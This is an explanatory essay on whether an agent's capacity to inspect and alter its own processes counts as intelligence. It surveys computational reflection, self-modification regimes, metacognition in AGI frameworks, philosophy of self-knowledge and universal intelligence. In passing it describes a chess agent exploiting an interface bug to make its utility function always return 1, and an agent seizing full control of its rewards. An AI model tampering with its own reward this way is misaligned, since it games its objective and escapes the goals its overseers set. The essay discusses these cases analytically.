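# Is an agent's ability to change its own processes part of its intelligence?

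## What it means for an agent to read and change its own processes

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Chess programs, warehouse robots and people are all agents. Most of what an agent observes and acts on lies outside it, but some agents can also observe their own internal processes and change them while they run. A person who notices that they have read a page without taking it in can reread it more slowly. A program can measure how much memory a calculation is using and switch to a method that uses less. Researchers disagree about how this ability relates to general intelligence, the capacity to do well across many kinds of task, partly because "self-modification" can mean anything from learning a phone number to rewriting one's own source code.

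Read access is an agent's ability to obtain information about its own internal processes, and write access is its ability to change them. Self-access means both together.

### Learning, training and self-modification

In the standard formal model of an agent, the agent takes an action $a_t$ at each time step $t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$ (whatever the agent observes). The sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, is the history, and a policy is the rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history. Actions in this model affect only the environment. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) object that this is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, since a robot with versatile arms could in principle damage or reprogram its own computer. They therefore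 split each action into two parts, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, p_{t+1})$, where $\check{a}_t$ acts on the world and $p_{t+1}$ specifies the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always specifies its current policy never modifies itself.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification on this definition. In Q-learning, for example, a program estimates how good each action is in each situation and updates the estimates as rewards come in. After a thousand steps, it may act quite differently in a familiar situation. But it has used the same rule for updating the estimates and acting on them the whole time, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that it follows a single policy. They contrast it with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

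The contrast is not sharp, because a Gödel machine also starts from some initial code, and that code and the incoming percepts together determine every later rewrite. An outside observer could therefore, in principle, write a single enormous rule for all its behavior as well. The difference lies in how the machine works inside, and *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (Goertzel, 2011) argues that the line there between learning and reprogramming depends on the design.

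Training is easier to distinguish from self-modification, which is a change in how a system works that the system itself produces. Developers train a neural network by running an optimizer, a separate program that adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. Training may transform the network, but the optimizer produces the change.

An agent can deliberately change its own processes by indirect means, as when somebody gives up sugar in order to think more clearly. The definition in Everitt and colleagues is broad enough to include such cases. Their examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock, because both end in a different future policy. That is too broad for a question about intelligence, since almost anything with a body can alter its own workings by colliding with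 something. The term "write access" is more useful if it covers only actions that target the process itself. The robot has write access in this sense because it edits its own code, but the dieter does not, because they only choose what to eat and their metabolism produces the change.

### Causal connection

In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out what a program needs to access its own processes directly. A program often runs under an interpreter, a second program that carries out its instructions. Smith (1982) observed in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* that a program normally cannot access its interpreter. The program can manipulate its data, but it cannot find out what search strategy the interpreter follows or how long the current problem has taken.

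Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, to remove this barrier. At any point, a 3-Lisp program can obtain a description of the state its interpreter was in a moment before. The description includes the environment, which records what each name stands for, and the continuation, which records the work that remains after the current step. The program can inspect and alter both, then resume from the altered version. It can also inspect and alter the procedures that do this. Smith therefore defined the language as an infinite tower of processes, each running the one below it, and showed that a finite machine can implement the tower.

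An agent's description of itself must be causally connected to the agent in both directions. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, compares a self-description without this connection to the words of a drunk who talks about the evils of drink without realising that they apply to him. To illustrate the connection, Smith describes a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs an account of what they were doing when the boat went over, not just a general account of themselves, and that account must then change how they paddle. This requirement separates reflection from the self-reference that logicians study. Smith noted that any general-purpose computer can run a model of itself, but the model need not affect the machine that runs it.

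Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, turned the requirement into a general definition. A system is causally connected to its domain if a change in either one leads to a corresponding change in the other. For example, a program that steers a robot arm is causally connected to the arm if its stored coordinates change when somebody pushes the arm, and the arm moves when the program changes the coordinates. A reflective system is causally connected to itself. Maes calls computation about the outside problem the object level and computation about that computation the reflective level. Maes's examples of reflective computation are ordinary and include keeping performance statistics, tracing errors and deciding which computation to pursue next.

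3-Lisp meets the requirement because the self-description a program receives is also the procedure that runs it, so the two cannot disagree. The drawback, Maes points out, is that the same code has to be clear enough to reason about and efficient enough to run. The alternative is a looser self-description, such as a statement that the computation must finish within a certain time, which the interpreter has to find a way to satisfy. Maes left open how far anyone could build such systems. People and neural networks have no guarantee like 3-Lisp's, so experiments have to establish whether their self-descriptions are accurate and whether those descriptions affect what they do.

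### What changes, and how

Causal connection determines whether a self-description matters to a system, but not which part of the system changes. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) sorts the parts of a system by function into rules, which constrain behaviour; modification mechanisms, which transform rules; and evaluation criteria, which select or judge the transformations. When a neural network is trained, the weights are the rules, the optimizer is the modification mechanism, and the loss function, which scores the network's errors, is the evaluation criterion. Koch calls the three together the system's organization, $\mathcal{O}$, and distinguishes it from the system's momentary state, $x$. At every step, the current state, the current organization and the surrounding world together determine the next state, and they may also produce a new organization.

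Self-modification requires a system's own operation to change its organization $\mathcal{O}$. A pocket calculator that shows a new number changes only its state $x$.

Koch distinguishes four regimes by the deepest part that changes. In the fixed regime, $\mathcal{O}$ does not change. A hand jerking back from a hot stove is an example if we consider only that moment, since even spinal reflexes can change over longer periods.

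In the local regime, a low-level rule changes while the mechanism and the criterion stay fixed. Koch's example is a classic model of conditioning, in which the strength $V$ of an animal's association between a signal and an outcome changes by $\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - V)$. Here $\lambda$ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. Each trial changes the rule, which is the association, but not the mechanism, which is the equation.

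A change belongs to the structural regime when it alters a modification mechanism or a control rule, meaning a rule that governs other rules. Koch illustrates this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the correct way to sort a deck changes without warning. One can describe a participant's performance in terms of a single card, the current task ("sort by color"), or the strategy of switching after persistent negative feedback. Moving to a new sorting rule reorganizes control, which is more than strengthening one association. Koch's machine example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, though its selection criteria still come from outside.

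In the evaluative regime, the criterion itself changes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent then scores perfectly whatever happens on the board. Koch finds no uncontroversial example among existing machines, and treats human cases, such as experiences that transform a person's preferences, as only suggestive. Changing the criterion also raises a logical difficulty, because something has to judge whether the new one is an improvement, and it must stay fixed while judging, even if it later becomes a target for change.

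The scheme classifies changes by their depth and by whether the system's representation of itself helps to cause them. A change is reflexive if that representation helps to cause it and blind otherwise. Depth and reflexivity are independent. A process like evolution could blindly overhaul a system's learning mechanism, while a person may make a reflexive change as small as adjusting how hard they press a pen. A system can also represent a part of itself without being able to influence it, as when somebody learns a fact about their own neurons from a measurement.

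An agent's access to its own processes is different from an engineer's access to them. Engineers can read and overwrite every weight in a neural network, while the network itself may have no representation of those weights and no way to change them. The reverse is often true of people, who can describe goals that neuroscientists can't readily find in their brains. For this reason, Koch distinguishes a system's internal access from a designer's external access. When people loosely call AI systems "transparent" or "modifiable", they often mean only the designer's access.

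These classifications also depend on the system boundary, the choice of what counts as the agent. A language model taken alone does not modify itself during fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), because the training program changes its weights. If the boundary includes both the model and the training program, the larger system does modify itself. Koch insists that widening the boundary only changes which system is being discussed and gives the original model no new power. When the same model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, its internal activity changes but its weights ordinarily do not.

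Koch's scheme and Everitt and colleagues' definition classify ordinary learning differently. Under Koch's scheme, a Q-learning program, taken together with its update procedure, modifies a local rule. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, it modifies nothing, because its function from histories to actions does not change. Koch's scheme suits the present question better because it is based on how the agent works internally. But it makes every learner a self-modifier, so the dispute about intelligence must be about a narrower ability, reflexive change, which requires read access and write access working together.

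### Two route-finding programs

Two hypothetical programs find routes through a city. Each one looks ahead through every sequence of turns up to a certain number of junctions, called the search depth, scores the places where the sequences end, and takes the first turn of the best one. With three choices at every junction, a depth of 6 means 729 sequences and a depth of 10 means 59,049. Deep search helps in a tangle of one-way streets but wastes time on an open road. Both programs start at depth 6. The adjustable program differs from the plain one only in that it can read its own search depth and the time its last search took, and can set a new depth while it runs.

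If both programs revise their estimates of traffic speed on each street, both modify local rules, and they do it equally well. If the adjustable program reads that its last search took forty seconds when the next junction is thirty seconds away, and lowers its search depth to 5 as a result, the change is reflexive. If a heat sensor in the same machine cut the depth automatically, without using any representation of the search, the change would be blind. A version that wrote its depth to a log and never used the entry would have only read access. An engineer can change the plain program's depth by editing a settings file, but this is the designer's access, and it counts as self-modification only if the engineer is considered part of the agent.

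It is harder to say whether changing the search depth belongs to the structural or the local regime. Search depth governs how the search runs, so it looks like a control rule, which would put the adjustable program in the structural regime. But if the program sets its depth by a fixed formula, one could equally call the depth an ordinary variable inside a larger fixed procedure. Koch reasons this way about neural networks that adapt within a task by a fixed procedure, and leaves them in the local regime. The same article proposes two empirical tests for such cases. The program clearly has self-access on either reading, but self-access is only a permission, which an agent can have without using it well. A program that reset its depth at random would have the same permission and find worse routes.

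There are three main views on whether the adjustable program is more intelligent than the plain one. On the first, self-access is part of general intelligence, so an agent without it is to that extent less intelligent. On the second, self-access is a separate dimension, on which two equally intelligent agents can differ. On the third, reading and resetting one's own search depth is an ordinary skill, the same kind of problem-solving as finding a way through the streets, but applied to an unusual object.

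## The view that access to oneself is part of intelligence

On the first view, the adjustable route-finder is more intelligent than the plain one because knowing and managing one's own thinking is part of intelligence, as memory and reasoning are. Supporters base their arguments on the abilities that make up human thought, what an agent needs to keep improving, and what rationality requires.

### Metacognition as a mental ability

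Metacognition is the knowledge, monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and some psychologists have long counted it as part of intelligence. In the 1980s Robert Sternberg divided the processes behind intelligent behavior into three kinds: performance components for carrying out a task, knowledge-acquisition components for learning how to do it, and metacomponents for planning the work, monitoring it and evaluating the result. Someone solving an analogy puzzle uses performance components to compare its terms, and metacomponents to decide how to approach it and when to try something else.

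An early description of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) included a similar idea. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, coined the term in 2001 for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book, published in 2007, made self-understanding a separate requirement alongside problem-solving. It described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could also solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones.

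Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of these. The paper defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. Its appendix breaks metacognition down as follows.

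| Part of metacognition | Abilities it includes |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing one's limitations, how one learns, what one has in memory, and how one tends to behave |
| Monitoring | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, judging how well one is learning something, noticing errors, and judging where a piece of information came from |
| Control | Adjusting actions or strategies to correct errors, and choosing how to learn, for example by dropping material one already knows |

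Knowledge and monitoring would normally use read access, and control would use write access. But the control in the table is modest. A system could have all of it without being able to change its own code or its learning mechanism.

The case for including metacognition rests on research into human cognition and on a hypothesis from Burnell and colleagues that a system markedly weak in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But they also think some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and they say researchers have yet to show how each faculty affects practical performance.

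Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that an agent needs metacognition to manage its strategies for solving problems. Many problems have no analytic solution, so people handle them with rules of thumb, analogies and other strategies, which often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice in some situations. An agent that has both needs to be able to choose between them, check that it has the information each one requires, and notice when the result makes no sense. In one of the paper's examples, an eminent cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she realizes that he knows more about the patient's history. An agent with only one strategy would have less to manage, but it would also be less general.

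Johnson and colleagues, however, call this ability wisdom, and they begin by observing that AI systems have become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. If they are right, much of what people ordinarily call intelligence can grow while metacognition lags behind.

### A rival list without metacognition

One objection to arguing from a list of faculties is that other researchers list different ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also names ten components, each worth 10% of a total score, but metacognition is not one of them. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. A few of its tests come close to metacognition. The memory retrieval tests include whether a system avoids making things up,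 and the reasoning tests include whether it can infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback, much as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. But a system could score 100% without being tested on whether it knows its own limits or chooses its own learning strategies.

Defenders of the DeepMind list can reply that Hendrycks and colleagues took their components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory mainly through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The method finds only the dimensions on which people differ in the tests psychologists chose to give them, so it misses any ability that nobody tested or that everyone has to much the same degree.

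Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, makes the related point that AI research in general is about the machinery all people share, and that the variation between them is a distraction. Complex evolved machinery has to be nearly universal. If the genes for five essential parts of the eye each occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. The absence of metacognition from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list and its presence on the DeepMind list are therefore both weak evidence about whether it is part of intelligence.

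A better test would be to supply the missing ability and see whether performance improves. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, an online essay, conjectures that weak metacognition explains much of the gap between language models and competent people. It relies largely on a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared the written reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. The people spent much more of their time thinking about their own strategy. The researchers then prompted models to use the kinds of thinking that had helped most on each type of task. According to the essay, this improved results substantially for some models and problems but worsened them almost as often, especially for weaker models.

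### What the scoring counts

Burnell and colleagues score what a whole system, including its built-in tools, can accomplish and ignore how it does so, which lets them compare people with machines of any design. But ignoring the method weakens the link between their framework and self-access. Suppose both route-finders have to estimate how likely their chosen route is to be the fastest. The adjustable program bases its estimate on its search depth. The plain program uses a table of past results, in which its routes through the old town were the fastest 60% of the time. If the two estimates are equally accurate, the programs get the same score for confidence, although only the adjustable one examined its own search.

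The framework therefore defines general intelligence by a set of achievements, and self-access is one means to them. A supporter of the first view can reply that no table of past results covers unfamiliar cities, so any system that does well across enough varied tests will need real access to its own workings. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which designs succeed. Burnell and colleagues also say that metacognitive knowledge could be a special case of knowledge about the world, which is close to the third view.

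Their scoring is also compatible with the second view. They give each system a separate result for each faculty, based on the percentage of a sample of adults that it outperforms, so two systems could match on nine faculties and differ on metacognition. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) likewise treats metacognition as one of five entries in an agent's profile. Whether metacognition is part of intelligence or a separate dimension depends on whether "intelligence" means the whole profile or only some of it. To make this more than a choice of words, defenders of the first view need to show that an agent without self-access will also fall short in other abilities.

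### The argument from improvement

Yudkowsky offers a reason to expect this. The 2002 paper describes intelligence as the ability to model, predict and manipulate reality, which includes one's own mind. Its example is a hypothetical AI called Aisa, which can detect when it uses a particular rule of thumb. By noticing when it tends to use the rule and what happens afterwards, Aisa learns to predict its own behavior. It then observes that giving a certain subprocess more computing power produces a useful kind of thought in certain situations, and starts doing so in those situations. At that point, its model of itself has the two-way causal connection that Maes required of a reflective system.

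A mind can be good at some things and poor at others, but getting better at learning or self-improvement tends to improve its other abilities too. Yudkowsky compares such abilities to the central squares of a chessboard. Human culture is a weakly self-improving process, because each discovery makes further discoveries easier while the brains that make them stay roughly the same. The effect goes further in a strongly self-improving process, where the improvements also change whatever is producing them. Yudkowsky calls an AI designed to work this way a "seed AI".

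Write access could also make an agent more general. *General intelligence*, a wiki entry, points out that human programmers have to use brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing. An AI that could rewrite its own code might give itself algorithms made for programming and for other subjects to which human brains are badly suited.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, apply the argument to agents built on language models. Their human example is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She knows that she has good endurance but poor agility, sees that the new sport requires ball handling, and remembers from her old sport that it helps to master the fundamentals first. She plans her training accordingly, tracks how many of her passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practice alone stops helping. Liu and van der Schaar divide what she does into metacognitive knowledge (of herself,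 the task and the available strategies), planning (what to learn and how) and evaluation (whether the learning is working). Metacognitive learning is intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions itself, and extrinsic when people or a fixed program make them.

They argue that fixed, extrinsic methods stop working when the agent moves to a new kind of task or outgrows the method. For example, a program that learns to reason by training on its own correct answers needs a way to tell which answers are correct, and it may have no such signal when it has to learn fine motor skills. An agent that learns by checking its own work outgrows that method if its ability to produce solutions improves so much faster than its ability to check them that the checks are no longer a useful guide.

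Existing agents fall at different points between the extremes. STaR, a 2022 method, has a language model attempt problems and then trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer. People designed the whole loop, and the model doesn't decide what or how to learn. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tracks the skills it has acquired and proposes its own next tasks. It outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by experts.

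### Whether improvement needs self-access

Yudkowsky's paper supports an objection to this view. A seed AI gains little from access to its code until it is intelligent enough to understand code, so general intelligence has to come first, and deep self-modification follows from it. People are the one established example of general intelligence, and Yudkowsky observes that they can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons. They also can't watch themselves form a memory or deliberately adjust the process that strengthens a skill. If general intelligence included access at that depth, people would not be generally intelligent. Yudkowsky also describes a weak AI's trouble understanding itself as one case of its trouble understanding any complex system, which fits the view that self-modification is an ordinary skill.

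Defenders of the first view can limit their claim to the shallower access that people do have. The athlete cannot adjust her synapses, but she can tell that a drill has stopped helping and replace it. Liu and van der Schaar mainly discuss this kind of access.

Another objection is that somebody else can do the adjusting. If STaR fails on a new kind of task, an engineer can redesign the loop, and the model will resume improving without any knowledge of how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar accept this, but they object to extrinsic methods because people have to keep stepping in, which is expensive and slow. They suggest that people and agents share the work, because an agent left to itself might get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from human values. In Koch's terms, the model and its engineers together form a system that revises how it learns, regardless of which part of the system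 contains the knowledge of how it learns.

A supporter can answer that the question is about the agent's own intelligence, and that a student who needs a tutor to choose every exercise is less capable than one who can choose well alone. But the tutored student may still know more mathematics today, so this answer works only if the ability to learn is part of present intelligence and doesn't only lead to higher intelligence later. The DeepMind list and the 2007 definition of AGI both count it as part of intelligence. By either standard, an agent whose only method of learning fails in unfamiliar subjects already lacks some generality. If no single method works everywhere, an agent without outside help has to switch between methods, and to switch sensibly it needs information about how its learning is going.

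There is little evidence so far that an agent needs more than one method of learning. Voyager chose its own tasks but acquired every skill by the same fixed procedure, and it still did better than the agents it was compared with. Liu and van der Schaar call their case studies preliminary and say that few agents, if any, revise how they learn. The evidence from human culture is mixed. People vary their study methods a great deal, but all of human knowledge has developed without anyone redesigning the underlying brain mechanisms.

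### Self-blindness

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker went further than either of these arguments, claiming that a rational agent could not lack knowledge of its own beliefs. He was arguing against the theory of inner sense, which holds that people learn about their own minds through something like perception. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) attributes two main claims to that theory: a mental state causes the person's belief that they are in it, and the state could exist without that belief.

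If both claims are true, the mechanism that detects a person's beliefs could fail while the rest of the mind worked perfectly, just as eyesight can fail in somebody who reasons well. Shoemaker calls this condition self-blindness. Self-blind people would have normal intelligence and rationality and would understand what a belief is, but they could find out what they believed only by observing their own behavior or examining their brains, as other people might. If self-access is a separate dimension from intelligence, equally intelligent agents can differ in what they can observe of themselves, so something like self-blindness must be possible.

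*Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) sets out Shoemaker's main argument, which supposes that a rational man called George is self-blind. George can see that something is wrong with asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", which philosophers call a Moore-paradoxical statement, so he avoids it. He also works out that he should answer "Do you believe that it is raining?" the same way as "Is it raining?" By continuing in this way, he behaves exactly like somebody with ordinary self-knowledge. But if George could be self-blind without any outward sign, everyone else might be self-blind too. Shoemaker finds it more reasonable to conclude that George is not self-blind, and that rationality brings knowledge of one's beliefs with it.

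Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, objects that the argument confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness, which is only one way of getting self-knowledge. Kind argues that George can know his beliefs without introspective access, from the same kind of evidence that other people have about them, and that this is enough to explain why he avoids Moore-paradoxical statements.

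Byrne and Paul argue that evidence of this kind would sometimes reveal that George differs from a normal person. Suppose his cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but he notices himself going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast indicate that it is raining, while his behavior indicates that he doesn't believe it. George will be puzzled, but a normal person would not be. Shoemaker had replied to such cases that George's evidence about his beliefs must include his evidence about the weather, which clearly indicates that he believes it is raining. But having evidence requires at least believing certain facts, so George could use this evidence only if he already knew some of his own beliefs.

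These objections leave self-blindness possible, though George could pass for normal on Kind's account and would occasionally slip on Byrne and Paul's. Byrne and Paul add that perfectly normal behavior would not prove much, since George might be good at faking self-knowledge. Even if his reasoning gave him real self-knowledge, other people might also have an inner sense, with reasoning as a backup. Similarly, people with red-green color blindness rely on other cues so successfully that nobody identified the condition until 1798.

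Shoemaker's supporters can use that last concession to argue that if reasoning alone can give George self-knowledge, any sufficiently rational agent can have it without special equipment. Alex Byrne has defended a theory of this kind, which Fricke (2018) considers promising in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*. Its central rule is that if something is the case, you should believe that you believe it. To find out whether you believe that it is raining, you consider the weather. The theory connects self-knowledge closely to intelligence by making it a product of ordinary reasoning about the world, but this suits the third view at least as well as the first. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, argues that a belief and the knowledge that one has it may be entirely distinct even if self-blindness is impossible. Self-knowledge could therefore be present in every rational mind without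 being part of what makes that mind rational.

### Reasoning about one's own reasons

Shoemaker also argued that agents need to know their beliefs in order to revise them rationally. Suppose you believe P and that if P then Q, and then find evidence that Q is false. In Shoemaker's view, you have to notice that "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" are inconsistent, and also be aware that you believe them, or at least have some reason to believe them. Noticing the inconsistency is not enough, on this view, because many inconsistent propositions have no bearing on what you believe.

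Fricke replies that you only need to notice that there are good reasons for each proposition and that they cannot all be true. Those are facts about the evidence, and they show that you have to give up at least one of the propositions. Someone who looks in a drawer and finds the key missing stops believing it is there. A dog that hears a food bag rustle and then gets no food also changes its expectations, presumably without reflecting that it had any. In the terms used earlier, Shoemaker holds that rational revision has to be reflexive, and Fricke answers that much of it can be blind.

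Shoemaker conceded that some revision happens automatically, but maintained that investigations are different, because a person who designs an experiment to settle a question has to keep track of what they believe and what they are trying to find out. Fricke accepts that scientists use such knowledge. But they keep it in notes and publications, which their colleagues can read just as well, so it is not obvious that the work depends on special access to their own minds.

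Tyler Burge's argument concerns a more demanding kind of thinking, critical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes this as reasoning in which one is aware of one's reasons as reasons. A detective reasons critically when she asks whether she suspects the butler because of the evidence or because he was rude to her. She has to know that she suspects him and have some idea why, and asking would have little point if the answer could not change her mind. Burge concludes that anyone capable of critical reasoning is entitled to rely on their judgments about their own thoughts.

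Part of Burge's account relies on judgments that make themselves true. If you judge that you are thinking that water is wet, you are thereby thinking it. The encyclopedia's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the concern that such judgments give people too little knowledge of their reasons to save them from simple logical errors. The detective may be certain that she is thinking about the butler's guilt without knowing that his rudeness caused the thought. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler (2018) also defends the view that self-knowledge rests on empirical grounds, against philosophers such as Burge who derive it from rational agency.

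A weaker form of Burge's argument survives these objections. The detective often doesn't need self-knowledge, because she can ask directly whether rudeness is evidence of murder. But if she habitually suspects rude people, she has to learn this about herself before she can allow for it. It doesn't matter here whether she learns it by introspection or from her old case files.

### From beliefs to the processes beneath them

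These philosophical arguments concern beliefs, intentions and reasons, whereas the two route-finders differ in their access to a search procedure. Suppose the plain program were as rational as a person and understood what a belief is. If a passenger asked whether it believed that Mill Street was closed, it could consult its map and answer, and it could drop the belief if it saw traffic moving along the street. But it could not change how many junctions ahead it searched, or even find out the number, since it could not learn that from the streets. It would therefore have all the self-knowledge that Shoemaker's argument requires without the access that distinguishes the adjustable program.

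People also have limited access to their own mental processes. As Yudkowsky puts it, you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus storing the memory. People are also often wrong about what caused their choices, even when they know what they chose. We don't usually conclude from this that people aren't rational.

Burge's argument is hard to extend downwards for a further reason. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Burge holds that judgments about one's own thoughts must be immune to brute error if they are to play their part in critical reasoning. A brute error comes from unlucky physical circumstances, whatever the state of the thinker's mind, as when unusual lighting makes a white wall look pink. Measurements of one's own processing are not immune to such errors. The adjustable program will misjudge how long its last search took if its clock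 runs slow, however well it reasons. Its read access works like perception, the model that Shoemaker rejected for knowledge of beliefs.

Revising a belief also differs from changing a process. Someone who wants to know whether the key is in the drawer looks in the drawer, and their belief adjusts automatically, whereas the adjustable program has to change its search depth directly.

A philosophical argument that extended to the search procedure would probably have to start from the agent's limits. Declan Smithies has argued that ideally rational thinkers know all of their beliefs, and *Book Symposium* (2021), a discussion of Smithies's work, questions whether such a result tells us anything about thinkers like us. The ideal case is even less informative for processes such as search, because an agent with unlimited time and memory could search as deeply as it liked without needing to monitor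 its use of either. A bounded agent does have to manage its time and memory, and Liu and van der Schaar trace the study of this problem to early work on metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to carry out.

For a bounded agent, the time a search takes can be a reason to think differently, just as a closed road is a reason to drive differently. When a search takes longer than the drive to the next junction, the plain program should search less deeply, but it can't change its search depth. Its designer could set a lower depth in advance, but a depth low enough for the busiest streets would produce worse routes everywhere else. How much the program loses by lacking self-access therefore depends on how much its circumstances vary and how well its designer can foresee them.

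## The view that access to oneself is a separate dimension

On the second view, two agents can be equally intelligent even if only one of them can read and change its own processes. This follows most directly from definitions of intelligence that are based on what an agent achieves and don't specify how it works internally.

### A score for behavior alone

The best-known definition of this sort comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence is, in essence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this as a formula:

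$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, modeled as a policy that assigns a probability to each possible action. An environment, $\mu$, assigns a probability to each percept. Every percept includes a reward between 0 and 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment over its whole future. The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

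The remaining term sets each environment's weight. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program scores higher if it tries actions and records which ones earn rewards, because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly, and Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

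The agent affects the score only through $V$. If two agents would choose each action with the same probability after every possible history, then in any environment they would have the same chance of meeting each history and the same expected total reward. Their values of $V$ would therefore match in every environment, and so would their scores. This would be true even if one agent adjusted its search depth as it ran, while the other looked up every action in an enormous table and had no access to its own workings.

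Legg and Hutter accept this result. The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar table to argue that a machine could seem intelligent without being so. They reply to him that they do not care how a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems. But the researcher R. R. Gudwin, whom they quote, thinks that judging intelligence requires examining a system's architecture as well as its behavior. Some later formal measures also reflect self-knowledge.

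The weighting is controversial too. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. But the two agents will still get the same score under any weighting if their expected rewards are the same in every environment.

An agent without self-access also gets the highest possible score. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. This procedure doesn't involve AIXI inspecting or changing itself. However, no computer could run AIXI, so we can learn little from it about agents that have to ration their computing.

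### What the tie leaves open

The same reasoning would separate almost anything from intelligence. The agent with the giant table doesn't plan or reason either, yet it scores the same as an agent that does both. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but don't require any particular set of them. Under their formula, self-access therefore has the same status as reasoning, which hardly anyone would call a separate dimension from intelligence.

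The tie also requires the two agents to act alike, and agents with different access often won't. If the adjustable route-finder takes better turns than the plain one in heavy traffic and does no worse elsewhere, it scores higher. $V$ also covers the agent's whole future, so an agent that will rewrite itself next year and earn more reward afterwards already gets credit for the improvement.

One benefit of self-access, faster decisions, may not affect an agent's score in this framework. The agent is defined as a function from histories to actions, so the time it spends choosing does not appear in the formula. A forty-second search does not lower the plain program's score unless the environment treats a late turn as a missed one. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the use of computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call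 it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter do have to exclude one kind of write access. An agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make its score meaningless. They compare this to taking drugs and suggest that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that provides the rewards. This example supports the second view better than the tie does, because more access raises the agent's score without making it better at solving problems.

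### The argument from permissions

One argument for the second view is that self-access, unlike reasoning, is a permission, which somebody else can grant or withdraw without changing how well the agent thinks. Suppose an administrator locks the file in which the adjustable route-finder stores its search depth. The program can still detect that the depth is too high and calculate a better one, but it can't save the change. When the administrator unlocks the file, the program can adjust its depth again without learning anything new.

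Thane Ruthenis makes a similar argument about people in the online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Ruthenis claims that a mind either has general intelligence, an algorithm for understanding and acting in any environment, or lacks it. Minds that have it can still differ in how much computing power the algorithm gets, how often they use it, how easily instincts override it, and how skilled they are at directing it.

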